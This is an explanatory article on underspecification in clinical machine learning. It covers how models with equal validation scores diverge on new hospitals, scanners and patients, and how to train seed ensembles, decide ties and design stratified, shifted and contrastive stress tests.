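# Stress tests for underspecification: how models with the same validation score differ on new clinical, imaging and genomic data

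## What underspecification is, and why a tied validation score can mislead

Underspecification is a gap between what people need from a machine-learning model and what their way of building and testing it ensures. A team can train several models with the same dataset, model type and training method, and get practically the same score on test data each time. Those models can still perform differently on images from a new camera, in another hospital or with a different group of patients, and the shared score doesn't show which of them will do well.

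*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) introduced the idea in this form. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) published the journal version under the same title, with examples from image recognition, language processing, medical imaging, health-record risk prediction and genomics. The problem matters in practice in medicine because a hospital normally receives one model from one training run and never sees the others that the same procedure could have produced.

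### How a model gets its validation score

A medical model of this kind is a function that takes in data, such as a retinal photograph or a patient's laboratory results, and outputs a probability of disease. Its output depends on a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm called the optimiser compares the model's outputs on a small batch of labelled examples with the correct labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times.

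Labelled medical images are scarce, so teams often start with a model already trained on a large general dataset (pre-training) and continue training it on a smaller medical one (fine-tuning). The training pipeline consists of the architecture, training data, settings, optimiser and random seed used to produce a model.

The random seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. In fine-tuning, most weights start from their pre-trained values, so the randomness comes mainly from the order of the examples and from any new parts the team has added. There is no medical reason to prefer one seed to another.

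Before training, the team also sets aside a random portion of the data. The model's performance on these held-out cases is its in-domain score. A common metric is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The effect of the random seed varies by model. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four chest X-ray models with seed 42, then again with seeds 123, 456 and 789, keeping every other setting identical. The between-seed standard deviation of the average AUC was 0.001 or less for two of them, X-WIN and RadJEPA, but 0.014 for a third, CheXWorld. CheXWorld and RadJEPA had both scored 0.616 with seed 42, but CheXWorld averaged 0.579 over the three new seeds. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of spread, but they were enough to show that the tie at seed 42 was unreliable.

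The held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, so the in-domain score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on further cases from that source. The score does not measure performance on patients from elsewhere or show which features of an image or a record the model relies on. Even within the source, it leaves unchecked some properties that a clinician would take for granted. For example, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer risk prediction, examined whether the predicted risk moves consistently in one direction as a single input rises.

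Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, is another. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ran medical vision-language models, which link images with text, under three seeds each while holding the data splits, settings and preprocessing fixed. The standard deviation of the calibration error across seeds was 0.25 for a variant built on BioMedCLIP and 2.49 for one built on MedCLIP. A developer who ran the MedCLIP variant only once would know little about how far to trust its stated confidence.

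### A set of equally good models

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of risk, a model's average error over the whole distribution P from which the training data come. Of the models that a pipeline could return, those whose risk on P is close to the minimum form a set, F*. The pipeline is underspecified when F* has many members. This is harmful when those members generalise differently, giving different results on data from some distribution other than P.

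F* may well contain a model that does everything a clinic needs, but the pipeline has no basis for selecting it over the others. Which model it returns depends on the random seed or some other arbitrary detail. A larger dataset from the same source doesn't solve this, because it only makes the estimate of risk on P more precise, and the models in F* all have the same risk on P.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a demonstration from outside medicine. The team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, varying only the seed. The fifty models performed almost equally well on the ordinary test photographs. On versions of the photographs with pixelation, motion blur and similar damage, performance on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more, and how well a model handled one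 kind of damage was a poor guide to how well it handled another. Heavy pre-training did not remove the problem, since a much larger model pre-trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

More recent work also finds differences between seeds inside medical models. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared how chest X-ray models arrange images internally, by checking which other images each model places nearest to a given one. Two models that had learned from diagnostic labels and differed only in seed or size shared few of these neighbours. Models trained with methods that do not depend on such labels shared many more. The study had three seeds per method, and models can arrange images differently yet give the same diagnoses. Still, the differences make it less safe to assume that two runs with the same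 score have learned the same thing.

### A worked example: the early weeks of an epidemic

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* illustrates the definition with a model small enough to work by hand. The SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people (the last having recovered or died), with S, I and R as their shares of the whole. It has two free numbers. β is the number of people whom one infected person infects per day while everybody is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The infected share then changes at the rate

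dI/dt = (βS − 1/D) × I

At the start, S is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts determine this difference but not the individual values of β and D.

If β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2 a day. The growth rate is the same if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, since 0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2. In both versions the number of infected people doubles about every three and a half days. In a city of a million that begins with ten infected people, the first version has about 545 infected on day 20 and the second about 543, a difference too small for any real surveillance system to detect.

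The peak is another matter. Infections stop rising when βS equals 1/D, which happens when S has fallen to 1/R₀. Here R₀ = βD is the basic reproduction number, the number of people whom one case infects in a fully susceptible population. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the infected share at that moment. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for R gives S = exp(−R₀ × R) when almost everyone is susceptible at the outset, and hence R = −(ln S)/R₀. The three shares add up to 1, so I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R₀. Setting S to 1/R₀ gives

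peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

*Exact and approximate analytic solutions in the SIR epidemic model* (2020) has the same formula with a small extra term for the share infected at the start. For the share of people infected by the end, R∞, Faris gives 1 − R∞ = exp(−R₀ × R∞), which you can solve on a calculator by repeated substitution.

| | β = 0.3, D = 10 days | β = 0.7, D = 2 days |
|---|---|---|
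| Early growth per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R₀ | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Peak infected share | about 30% | about 4.5% |
| Share infected by the end | about 94% | about 51% |

In the city of a million, 300,000 people are infected at the same time in the first version and 45,000 in the second. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) explains that R₀, the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate, determines whether the epidemic ever exceeds the capacity of medical care, and that R₀ can't be calculated from the difference between the two rates.

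Epidemiologists encountered this problem before machine-learning researchers named it. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) showed that reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 fit the same early growth rate equally well. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) found that the plausible parameter values first cluster along a line where they all produce the same growth rate, and that the true height and timing of the peak become clear only once infections begin to saturate.

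In machine-learning terms, β and D are the weights, and the early weeks supply the training data. Holding out a random fifth of the early days would not distinguish the two versions, since both fit those days equally well. A fitting algorithm ends up somewhere on the line β − 1/D = 0.2, at a point that depends on where it started. Separating the candidates would take a different kind of information, such as a direct measurement of how long patients stay infectious.

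### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Two older terms describe related ideas. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 about sets of models with similar error rates, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) credits him with bringing the term "Rashomon effect" into the field. The term comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman was concerned with explanation, because if several models fit equally well and each implies a different account of the data, an analyst has no grounds for believing any one of them.

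The Rashomon set is the full collection of such models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as every model in a given class whose error on a test set is at most ε above that of a satisfactory reference model, with ε a tolerance the analyst states. This is close to F*, but with a finite dataset in place of the whole distribution. Tied models, which come from one pipeline and have equal in-domain scores within a stated tolerance, are a sample from the set. Ten seeds yield at most ten of its members, and the pipeline may never produce many of the others.

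Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with equivalent overall performance make conflicting predictions for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Each of four simple classifiers misclassifies a different group and gets the other three right. All four are therefore 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree about 50 people. In real data on reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made the opposite prediction for over 17% of individuals.

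*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) treats the three ideas as closely related, and they are, but one can occur with little or none of another. Two models might agree on almost every patient at the training hospital and diverge on images from a new scanner, which is underspecification with hardly any in-domain multiplicity. Or they might disagree about many individual patients and still have the same AUC at every hospital tested. In that case, a hospital's average results don't depend on the seed, but an individual patient's result still does.

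### When every model fails together

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, which every well-fitted model shares because a misleading cue predicts the label in the training data. A well-known example of structural failure comes from skin cancer detection. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. If ink appears mostly around melanomas in the training images, it predicts melanoma just as well in held-out images from the same clinics.

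*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured the effect of ink markings on a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. Without ink, the network's specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, was 84.1% (17 false alarms). With ink, it fell to 45.8% (58 false alarms). Cropping the images to the mole raised it to 97.2% (3 false alarms). The AUC, which measures how well the network ranks cases, fell much less with ink, from 0.969 to 0.922, so a reader who looked only at the AUC would have missed most of the drop in performance.

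The study conjectures that ink was over-represented among the melanomas in the training images. It tested only one network, so it contains no direct evidence that retrained copies would share the fault. There is still good reason to expect that they would. Where ink does accompany melanoma, a model that ignores it gives up a useful predictor, and validation on images from the same source favours models that use it.

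The two faults need different remedies. Retraining with another seed does not fix a structural failure; that requires changing the data or the task, as cropping did. In an underspecified pipeline, some of the models may already behave well, and an additional requirement can identify them. On new data, a structural failure lowers the scores of all the retrained copies by similar amounts, while underspecification makes their scores vary widely. A pipeline with both faults produces a lower average score and a wide spread.

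A developer cannot tell from one model which of these patterns is present, so they train several that differ only in their seed and confirm that the models tie on held-out data. They then run stress tests on each model, using inputs chosen to check a required behaviour that the in-domain score does not check: performance in a patient subgroup, on data from a new site, or after a controlled change to the input. The developer compares how much the models' results vary on the stress tests with how much their in-domain scores vary, and then selects a model that meets the requirement, changes the pipeline, or keeps the model out of use.

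## Training a set of models that tie on validation data

A set of retrained models is only informative if the team knows what differed between the runs and has good reason to treat their in-domain scores as equal. It helps to write down before training what will vary between runs and how close scores must be to count as tied, because it is easy to adjust the tolerance or drop an inconvenient run afterwards until the models look as similar or as different as someone hoped.

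### What to vary

Most teams change the random seed of the final training stage. This seed controls the data order and the starting weights of the new last layer, which turns image features into a diagnosis. In networks that use dropout, it also controls which units are randomly switched off at each training step. Changing all of these together shows how much the result would vary if the team ran its pipeline again.

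Giving each source of randomness its own seed shows where the variation comes from. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 small networks, varying only the starting weights, only the data order, only the dropout pattern, or all three. On a dataset of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for starting weights, 1.2 for data order, 0.9 for dropout and 1.5 for all three together. On a standard set of small photographs, all four figures were 0.3 or 0.4. Changing the starting weights often caused more disagreement about individual cases too, even though fewer of those models came close to the best score. None of the data were medical. The networks also learned from scratch, and starting weights probably matter less in fine-tuning.

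Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model share whatever that model learned, so their agreement doesn't show that a second pre-training run would give the same result. Testing this requires repeating pre-training with a different seed, which takes a lot of compute. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* used only one seed per training method for its randomly initialised control, because a second full set would have doubled the training.

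Teams can also vary design choices that they can't settle by validation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* varied the type of recurrent unit, the part of a network that carries information from one time step of a health record to the next. The 30 fine-tuned copies of its large image classifier also differed in the initial weights of the last layer, which were zeros, uniform random numbers or normally distributed ones. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was 86.2%, give or take 0.09 points. Teams can also vary the learning rate and batch size, and *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) adds feature selection and how the team formulates the problem. Models that differ in design belong in a separate group from models that differ only in seed. The spread among models with different designs shows how much the team's decisions matter, and it can be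 larger or smaller than the variation within one fixed pipeline.

### What to hold fixed

Every run should use the same split of patients into training, validation and test data. If the splits differ, scores vary partly because the models are evaluated on different patients, and the team cannot compare two models case by case. Preprocessing should also stay the same, because a change in how the software resizes or normalises an image could be mistaken for an effect of the seed.

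Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) went further in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, where the medical image models differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. They also fixed the number of passes through the data (epochs), used the same GPU for every model in a group and ran the software in deterministic mode. They chose the learning rate with seed 0 and reused it for every other seed. This could have favoured seed 0, but its model did not stand out from the others.

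A stopping rule can wrongly exclude models that train slowly. *Eddeep* (2026), which corrects distortions in diffusion MRI scans, trained its registration network with six seeds. Most runs made no progress for 4 to 12 epochs and then improved abruptly, but one stayed on the initial plateau for 47 epochs. All six eventually reached almost the same validation loss. A limit of 40 epochs, or a rule that stops training after 20 epochs without improvement, would have made the slow run look like a failure.

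If the real pipeline has such a limit, the team should count the failure. But a run that fails on validation data isn't a tied model, because ordinary validation would have caught it. Training curves usually show this kind of failure, and the team should check them before anyone sees the stress-test results. Teams that use validation scores to choose the best epoch should also check for ties on a separate held-out set, since choosing the best of many epochs slightly inflates the validation score.

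### Deciding that the models tie

The simplest rule for deciding which models tie is a fixed tolerance, the ε in the definition of the Rashomon set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) recommends setting ε to reflect the uncertainty in the reference model's performance, which a team can estimate by repeatedly resampling the data.

Other teams base the threshold on the spread between seeds. *Nanopath* (2026), a project on pathology models, treats a gain of more than 0.004 in its overall score as reliable, based on six retrained models. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) specified in advance that a gain in accuracy on retinal photographs had to exceed the variation between seeds and appear in all three seeds. It put that variation at 0.0045, or about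 three of the 656 test images. No single threshold suits every task. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected between-seed standard deviations from medical imaging studies and found that they ranged from 0.002 to 0.024.

The tolerance has to apply to the metric that matters in use. Watson-Daniels and colleagues warn that models with nearly equal loss, the error that training minimises, can have quite different AUCs. Even models that tie on several metrics can give the same person very different risks. In one of their constructed examples, two models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89, calibration errors of 17% and 16%, and the same yes-or-no prediction for every case. Yet one gave a particular case a risk of 9.3% and the other gave it 40.0%.

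Unlike a fixed tolerance, the Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for the number of test cases. It is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the 95% interval is roughly 88.0% to 91.8%. The lower limit is the true accuracy at which the chance of 900 or more correct answers is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the true accuracy at which the chance of 900 or fewer is 2.5%.

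Lockfisch and colleagues treat two models as tied when their intervals overlap. In this example, a second model's interval would overlap with the first's until its score fell to about 858, so models four percentage points apart would still count as tied. They call the method conservative, which is true if the aim is to avoid claiming a difference that isn't there, but it is a lenient way to establish a tie.

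The overlap rule also ignores the fact that both models saw the same cases. McNemar's test uses this by looking only at cases where exactly one of the two models is right. If the first model alone is right on b cases and the second alone on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 indicates a difference at the 5% level. Suppose the second model gets 880 right, so that b − c is 20. The result then depends on how often the models disagree:

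| Rule | Disagree on 30 cases (25 against 5) | Disagree on 160 cases (90 against 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1 percentage point | No tie | No tie |
| Overlapping Clopper-Pearson intervals | Tie | Tie |
| McNemar's test | Difference detected (13.3) | No difference detected (2.5) |

The number of models that tie depends heavily on the rule. For one architecture on abdominal CT images, Lockfisch and colleagues found that 48 of 50 models tied with the best one under the overlap rule, but only eight of the other 49 did under McNemar's test on the validation set. The latter number rose to 42 when they used the model from their original tuning run as the reference instead. Part of the best model's score is probably luck on those particular images, so comparing the others with it exaggerates the gaps. Choosing the reference model before looking at the scores is safer. With 49 tests at the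 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three significant differences on average, even if all the models were equally good.

None of these tests proves that two models are equal. A non-significant result may only mean there were too few cases to detect the difference. To support a tie, the team needs to estimate the difference and check that its whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Suppose two models each get 900 of the same 1,000 cases right and disagree on 60, with 30 in each direction. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +1.5 percentage points. This supports a tie if the tolerance is two points, but not if it is one. A one-point tolerance would take about 2,300 cases at the same rate of disagreement.

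If models count as tied until their intervals separate, almost any models will tie on a small validation set. The breast ultrasound dataset that Lockfisch and colleagues used has 78 validation images. For three of the four architectures, the best model had an error rate of 5.1%, or four mistakes, and another model's error rate could reach almost 21.8%, or 17 mistakes, before the intervals separated. On retinal scans with 10,832 validation images, one architecture's best model had an error rate of 2.0%, and the limit for another model was 2.6%. A developer with 78 images can still run stress tests, but shouldn't describe the tied models as equally accurate.

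*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes a further check after the stress tests, correlating the models' in-domain ranking with their stress-test ranking. If models with slightly better in-domain scores consistently do better on the stress test, the tolerance for treating models as tied was probably too loose, and in-domain validation could have identified the better models.

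### How many seeds to train

The number of runs needed depends on what the team wants to estimate. If scores are roughly normally distributed across seeds, the chi-squared distribution gives a 95% interval for the true between-seed standard deviation. The table lists this interval as a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, along with the chance of seeing at least one bad model if one run in ten produces one.

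| Seeds | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Chance of at least one bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate | 27% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | 41% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 65% |
| 29 | 0.79 to 1.35 times | 95% |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 times | 99.5% |

Recent papers often train three seeds, which is too few to estimate spread well. *Nanopath* trained two versions of its model with three seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.0023 and 0.0004. With so few runs, the two versions could easily have the same true spread, even though the first estimate is more than five times the second. Even the pooled estimate from all six runs, 0.0017, is compatible with a true value of 0.0048, which is higher than the project's threshold of 0.004 for a reliable gain.

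Finding a rare failure takes more training runs than roughly estimating how much results vary between runs. If a fault affects one run in ten, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. Even if ten runs show no fault, it could still affect about a quarter of all runs.

Estimating the share of models that tie takes even more runs. Apicella and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller groups from their pools of 100 models and recalculated the share within a given tolerance of the best. The typical estimate differed from the full pool's figure by 14 percentage points with groups of ten, and by about three points with groups of 50. One reason is that the best model in a larger pool tends to be better, which raises the standard for the others.

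Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum for a first look at the spread between models, and about 30 make sense when a fault that appears in one in ten models would matter clinically. Thirty runs are practical for models that take an hour to fine-tune. If each run requires pre-training a large model, a team may have to settle for three and report the resulting wide interval.

### Searching for tied models that reseeding misses

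Even a small network can have far more tied solutions than a handful of training runs with different seeds will reveal. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) describes an early experiment in which Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times on data with three input variables and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Reseeding gives a lower bound on the variety of tied models, because adding another tied model can widen the range of predictions for a patient or reveal a new disagreement but can't remove a disagreement already found. The between-seed standard deviation estimates how much one pipeline varies. With few seeds, that estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't a lower bound.

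Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so retraining it with different seeds gives practically the same model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues instead searched for alternatives by refitting the model for each person in the data while forcing that person's predicted risk above or below a chosen value. They kept each refitted model whose overall loss stayed within the tolerance. In breast cancer data with a tolerance of 1%, the risk estimate could change by at least 20 percentage points for 35.3% of people. Any single competing model would change at most 3.6% of the estimates by that much, so the 35.3% comes from many different models.

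The method requires a training problem with one best solution, which deep networks don't have. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes two alternatives. Adversarial weight perturbation adjusts the weights of a trained network to push its prediction for one case towards each possible class, while keeping the overall loss within the tolerance. The paper's own method applies dropout to a trained network to create many altered copies without retraining, then keeps those that still perform well enough. It was 20 to 5,000 times faster than methods such as retraining. Because both techniques start from one trained model, they may miss solutions that work very differently.

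Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models side by side and penalise them for relying on the same features. They measure reliance with the input gradient g, a list of numbers that shows how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each part of the input. For each training example, the method minimises the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary prediction loss, averaged over the models
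- λ₁ × cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ), averaged over pairs of models
- λ₂ × ‖P(gᵢ) − gᵢ‖², averaged over the models

The cosine term is zero when two gradients are at right angles, meaning that small changes in the input affect the two models independently. An image has so many pixels that models can meet this condition by reacting to isolated dots, without ever disagreeing about a realistic image. The last term prevents this by penalizing the part of each gradient that lies outside the directions in which natural images vary. P projects a gradient onto these directions, which the method learns beforehand from unlabelled examples. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

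The team first tried the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any of the four was enough to predict the label. In each of four tests, only one picture was informative, and it was a different one each time. Ordinary training produced models that used the digit and did no better than chance on the other tests, for an average accuracy of 62.5%. Among eight models trained with both penalties, the best model for each test averaged 76.2%. The team then fine-tuned each model on the parts of the image it relied on most, and trained new models on the combined features of the best pairs. This raised the average to 85.4%, almost matching the 85.5% from training directly on data from the test conditions. With the cosine penalty alone, 1,024 models reached only 71.9%.

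The medical test used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labelled as tumour or normal, with training, validation and test images from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues trained only a new linear classifier on the fixed features of an existing network. Changing the classifier's seed barely changed its accuracy. The cosine penalty produced a wide range of results, some better than the ordinary classifier and some worse, and in-domain accuracy did not predict which models would do better. The table gives the accuracy of the best model from each run, averaged over six seeds.

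| Training method | New hospitals, validation set | New hospitals, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| With the cosine penalty | 85.3% | 74.6% |
| Also restricted to natural variation | 88.4% | 81.6% |
| Also with fine-tuning and combined features | 88.4% | 82.5% |

Reaching these figures requires knowing which model is best at the new hospitals. The models that did best on the validation hospitals were typically not the best on the test hospitals, so a team without labelled images from its own site could easily pick the wrong one. A small labelled sample may be enough, because accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. Gains were smaller on a third task, yes-or-no questions about photographs. The best of three models improved from 66.5% to 72.5% on questions with unusual answers, and from 67.9%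 to 68.7% on the ordinary validation questions.

More recent studies have mostly kept to retraining. Apicella et al. and Lockfisch et al. both built their sets this way, so the variety they report is a lower bound too. Training for diversity also has a drawback as a diagnostic, because the added penalties change the pipeline. A model found this way shows that the data allow a different solution, but not how often, if ever, the original pipeline would produce it. Reseeding is therefore the better test for a hospital that wants to know how much its next retrained model could differ from the current one. Training for diversity is more useful when a developer suspects that the data contain a better cue than the one all the reseeded models use.

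## Designing stress tests for clinical data

Once a team has a set of models with the same validation score, it needs tests on which those models could differ. It is better to start with a sentence describing what the model has to do in use than with whatever image-corruption software is at hand. A drop in accuracy on blurred images means little if nobody knows whether the clinic will produce such images.

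### From a requirement to a test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses the term "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can prove false. Ordinary validation checks only a narrow contract, which covers average performance on future data from the same source as the training data.

The claim that a model "works on cameras not seen in training" falls outside that contract, and it is too vague for any result to contradict. To make it testable, the team has to specify the inputs, the metric and the result that counts as a failure. For example, the team could claim that the AUC on images from each of two camera models not used in training or tuning is at most 0.03 below the in-domain AUC, when the new images have the same disease prevalence and age mix as the in-domain test set. A model with an AUC of 0.94 in-domain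 and 0.89 on one of the new cameras would fail this test.

The limit of 0.03 is a clinical judgement, and the team should set it before anyone sees the results. The team also has to avoid using images from the new cameras in any decision before the test, including the choice of the best epoch, or the cameras no longer count as unseen.

A requirement based on AUC alone may be too lenient. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that most external AUCs were 0.90 or higher, but that specificity and calibration often got worse. Lower specificity would mean more false alarms at a hospital that uses the developer's decision threshold, so the requirement should also cover performance at that threshold.

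In some fields, a clinical cut-off provides a natural definition of failure. Radiologists estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray and compare it with the child's actual age. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, describe development as delayed or advanced when bone age is more than two standard deviations from actual age. An error that moves a child across this cut-off is clinically significant, so an eight-month error can change one child's diagnosis but not another's.

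Here is how three requirements for a bone-age model could become tests. The limits are only illustrations.

| Requirement | Test | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Works equally well for girls and boys | Split the test set by sex | Average errors differ by more than 2 months |
| Works on a new make of X-ray machine | Use images from a make absent from training | Average error rises by more than 2 months |
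| Does not depend on how the hand lies on the plate | Rotate each image by 5, 10 and 20 degrees | More than 1% of children change diagnostic category |

### Three kinds of stress test

The tests in the table are examples of stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluation, in that order. Eche, Schwartz and colleagues brought this scheme to radiology in *Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2021). According to Gao's summary in *Exploring Model Generalizability*, they distinguish narrow generalisation, to new data with the same distribution as the training data, from broad generalisation, to data that may have a different distribution. A random hold-out set can reveal a failure of narrow generalisation, such as overfitting. To test broad generalisation, they want developers to add all three kinds of stress test to the testing phase, and they suggest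 that these could become a standard for imaging models, as crash tests are for cars.

In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025) found that there was still no consensus on what stress testing covers. When a developer claims that a model "passed stress testing", readers therefore learn little unless they also have a list of the tests and their limits.

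A stratified evaluation divides an existing test set D′ by some feature A, such as sex or the type of scanner. The stratum for the value a is

D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) in D′ : Aᵢ = a}

where xᵢ is the input for case i and yᵢ its correct label. The team calculates the same metric in each stratum and compares the results.

The feature should be one that could plausibly mislead the model. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, with a chest drain. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model could learn to detect it instead of the air. It would then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification* checked for this in 2,557 chest X-ray studies, with separate results for patients with a drain, fractures or air under the skin, and for patients imaged upright or not.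 Three thoracic radiologists had to label these features, except for the patient's position, which came from the radiographers' annotations.

Stratifying needs no new patients, but it can't reveal problems with a feature that nobody recorded or a scanner that the source never used. Small strata also give noisy results. External data is worth stratifying too, because a good average can hide poor performance in a subgroup. Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, found that a bone-age model generalised well to an external test set but had clinically significant biases related to sex, age and sexual maturity.

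A shifted evaluation uses test data from a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution P in a specific way. Researchers can collect data from a new source, or apply a transformation T to existing inputs and test on (T(x), y). Using a transformation assumes that the original label y is still correct, which is true of a slightly darker X-ray but not of one so dark that no radiologist could read it.

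Testing a model on data from a new hospital shows whether its average performance holds up, but not why it changed, because the scanners, patients and labelling habits all differ at once. An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 X-rays right. After a change in brightness, it gets 50 of those wrong but 50 of the others right. Accuracy is still 90%, though the model's answer changed for 100 X-rays.

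A contrastive evaluation would find those 100 patients, because it compares versions of the same input. Each case becomes a matched set

zᵢ = (T₁(xᵢ), T₂(xᵢ), …, Tₖ(xᵢ))

and the team calculates a metric within the set, such as the difference between the highest and lowest prediction. If the prediction ought to stay the same, the test doesn't even need a correct label, so a hospital can run it on its own unlabelled images. With health records, the same design can alter the recorded time of an admission and leave everything else unchanged.

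However, a model can be consistent without being accurate. One that predicts a bone age of 120 months for every child passes every rotation test. Contrastive tests also cover only the changes their designers thought of.

As with the in-domain test set, all the tied models should receive the same stress-test images, with the same random transformations.

### The bone-age stress test

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Deep Learning Bone Age Algorithm* (Santomartino and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind in radiology. The model tested, from the company 16Bit, had won a 2017 bone-age competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and anyone could use it through a web browser at the time.

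AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reported results the team presented at RSNA's annual meeting. The team tested the model on 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, a collection not used to develop the model. The model's average error did not differ significantly between the two sets, so it did well by the usual standard of external validation.

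The team then rotated and flipped the images, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, inverted the pixels, and added the marker that distinguishes left from right. Every group of changes except the marker significantly increased the error. Turning the images upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months and led to 30% more clinically significant errors. The average predicted age fell by about three years, from 135.2 to 97.8 months, so most of the error was underestimation.

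At the meeting, a representative of 16Bit asked how often hospitals upload hand X-rays upside down. Santomartino replied that some of the changes were extreme, but that rotated or oversaturated images were not uncommon in practice, and that milder changes also affected the error and the diagnosis.

In the 2024 paper, the proportion of clinically significant errors changed significantly under 57% of the transformations applied to the Digital Hand Atlas. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* reported this as clinically significant errors in 57% of the model's interpretations, which would be a far worse result. The percentage of transformations that change the error rate depends on which transformations the testers chose, and it doesn't measure how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

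The team tested one finished model through an interface its developers provided, so the results don't show whether retrained copies would make the same mistakes.

### Real cohorts and how to match them

Images from real patients elsewhere are the most direct evidence because they contain the differences a model will meet, including those nobody thought to simulate. Gao describes a systematic review of deep-learning models for radiological diagnosis in which 81% of the models performed worse on external data. For 24%, performance dropped by 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

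Before attributing such a drop to the model, a team has to rule out a change in the patients. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, Philips and IDC, in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Pneumonia appeared in 6.1% of the test images from one make but only 2.0% of those from the other.

Imagine a model that detects 80% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other patients, whatever the scanner:

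| | Prevalence 6.1% | Prevalence 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia per 1,000 | 61 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 49 | 16 |
| False alarms | 94 | 98 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 34% | 14% |

Precision falls by more than half, even though the model works as well as before. Stammel and colleagues measured performance on these X-rays by average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds and so also depends on prevalence. A model that ranks patients at random has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence.

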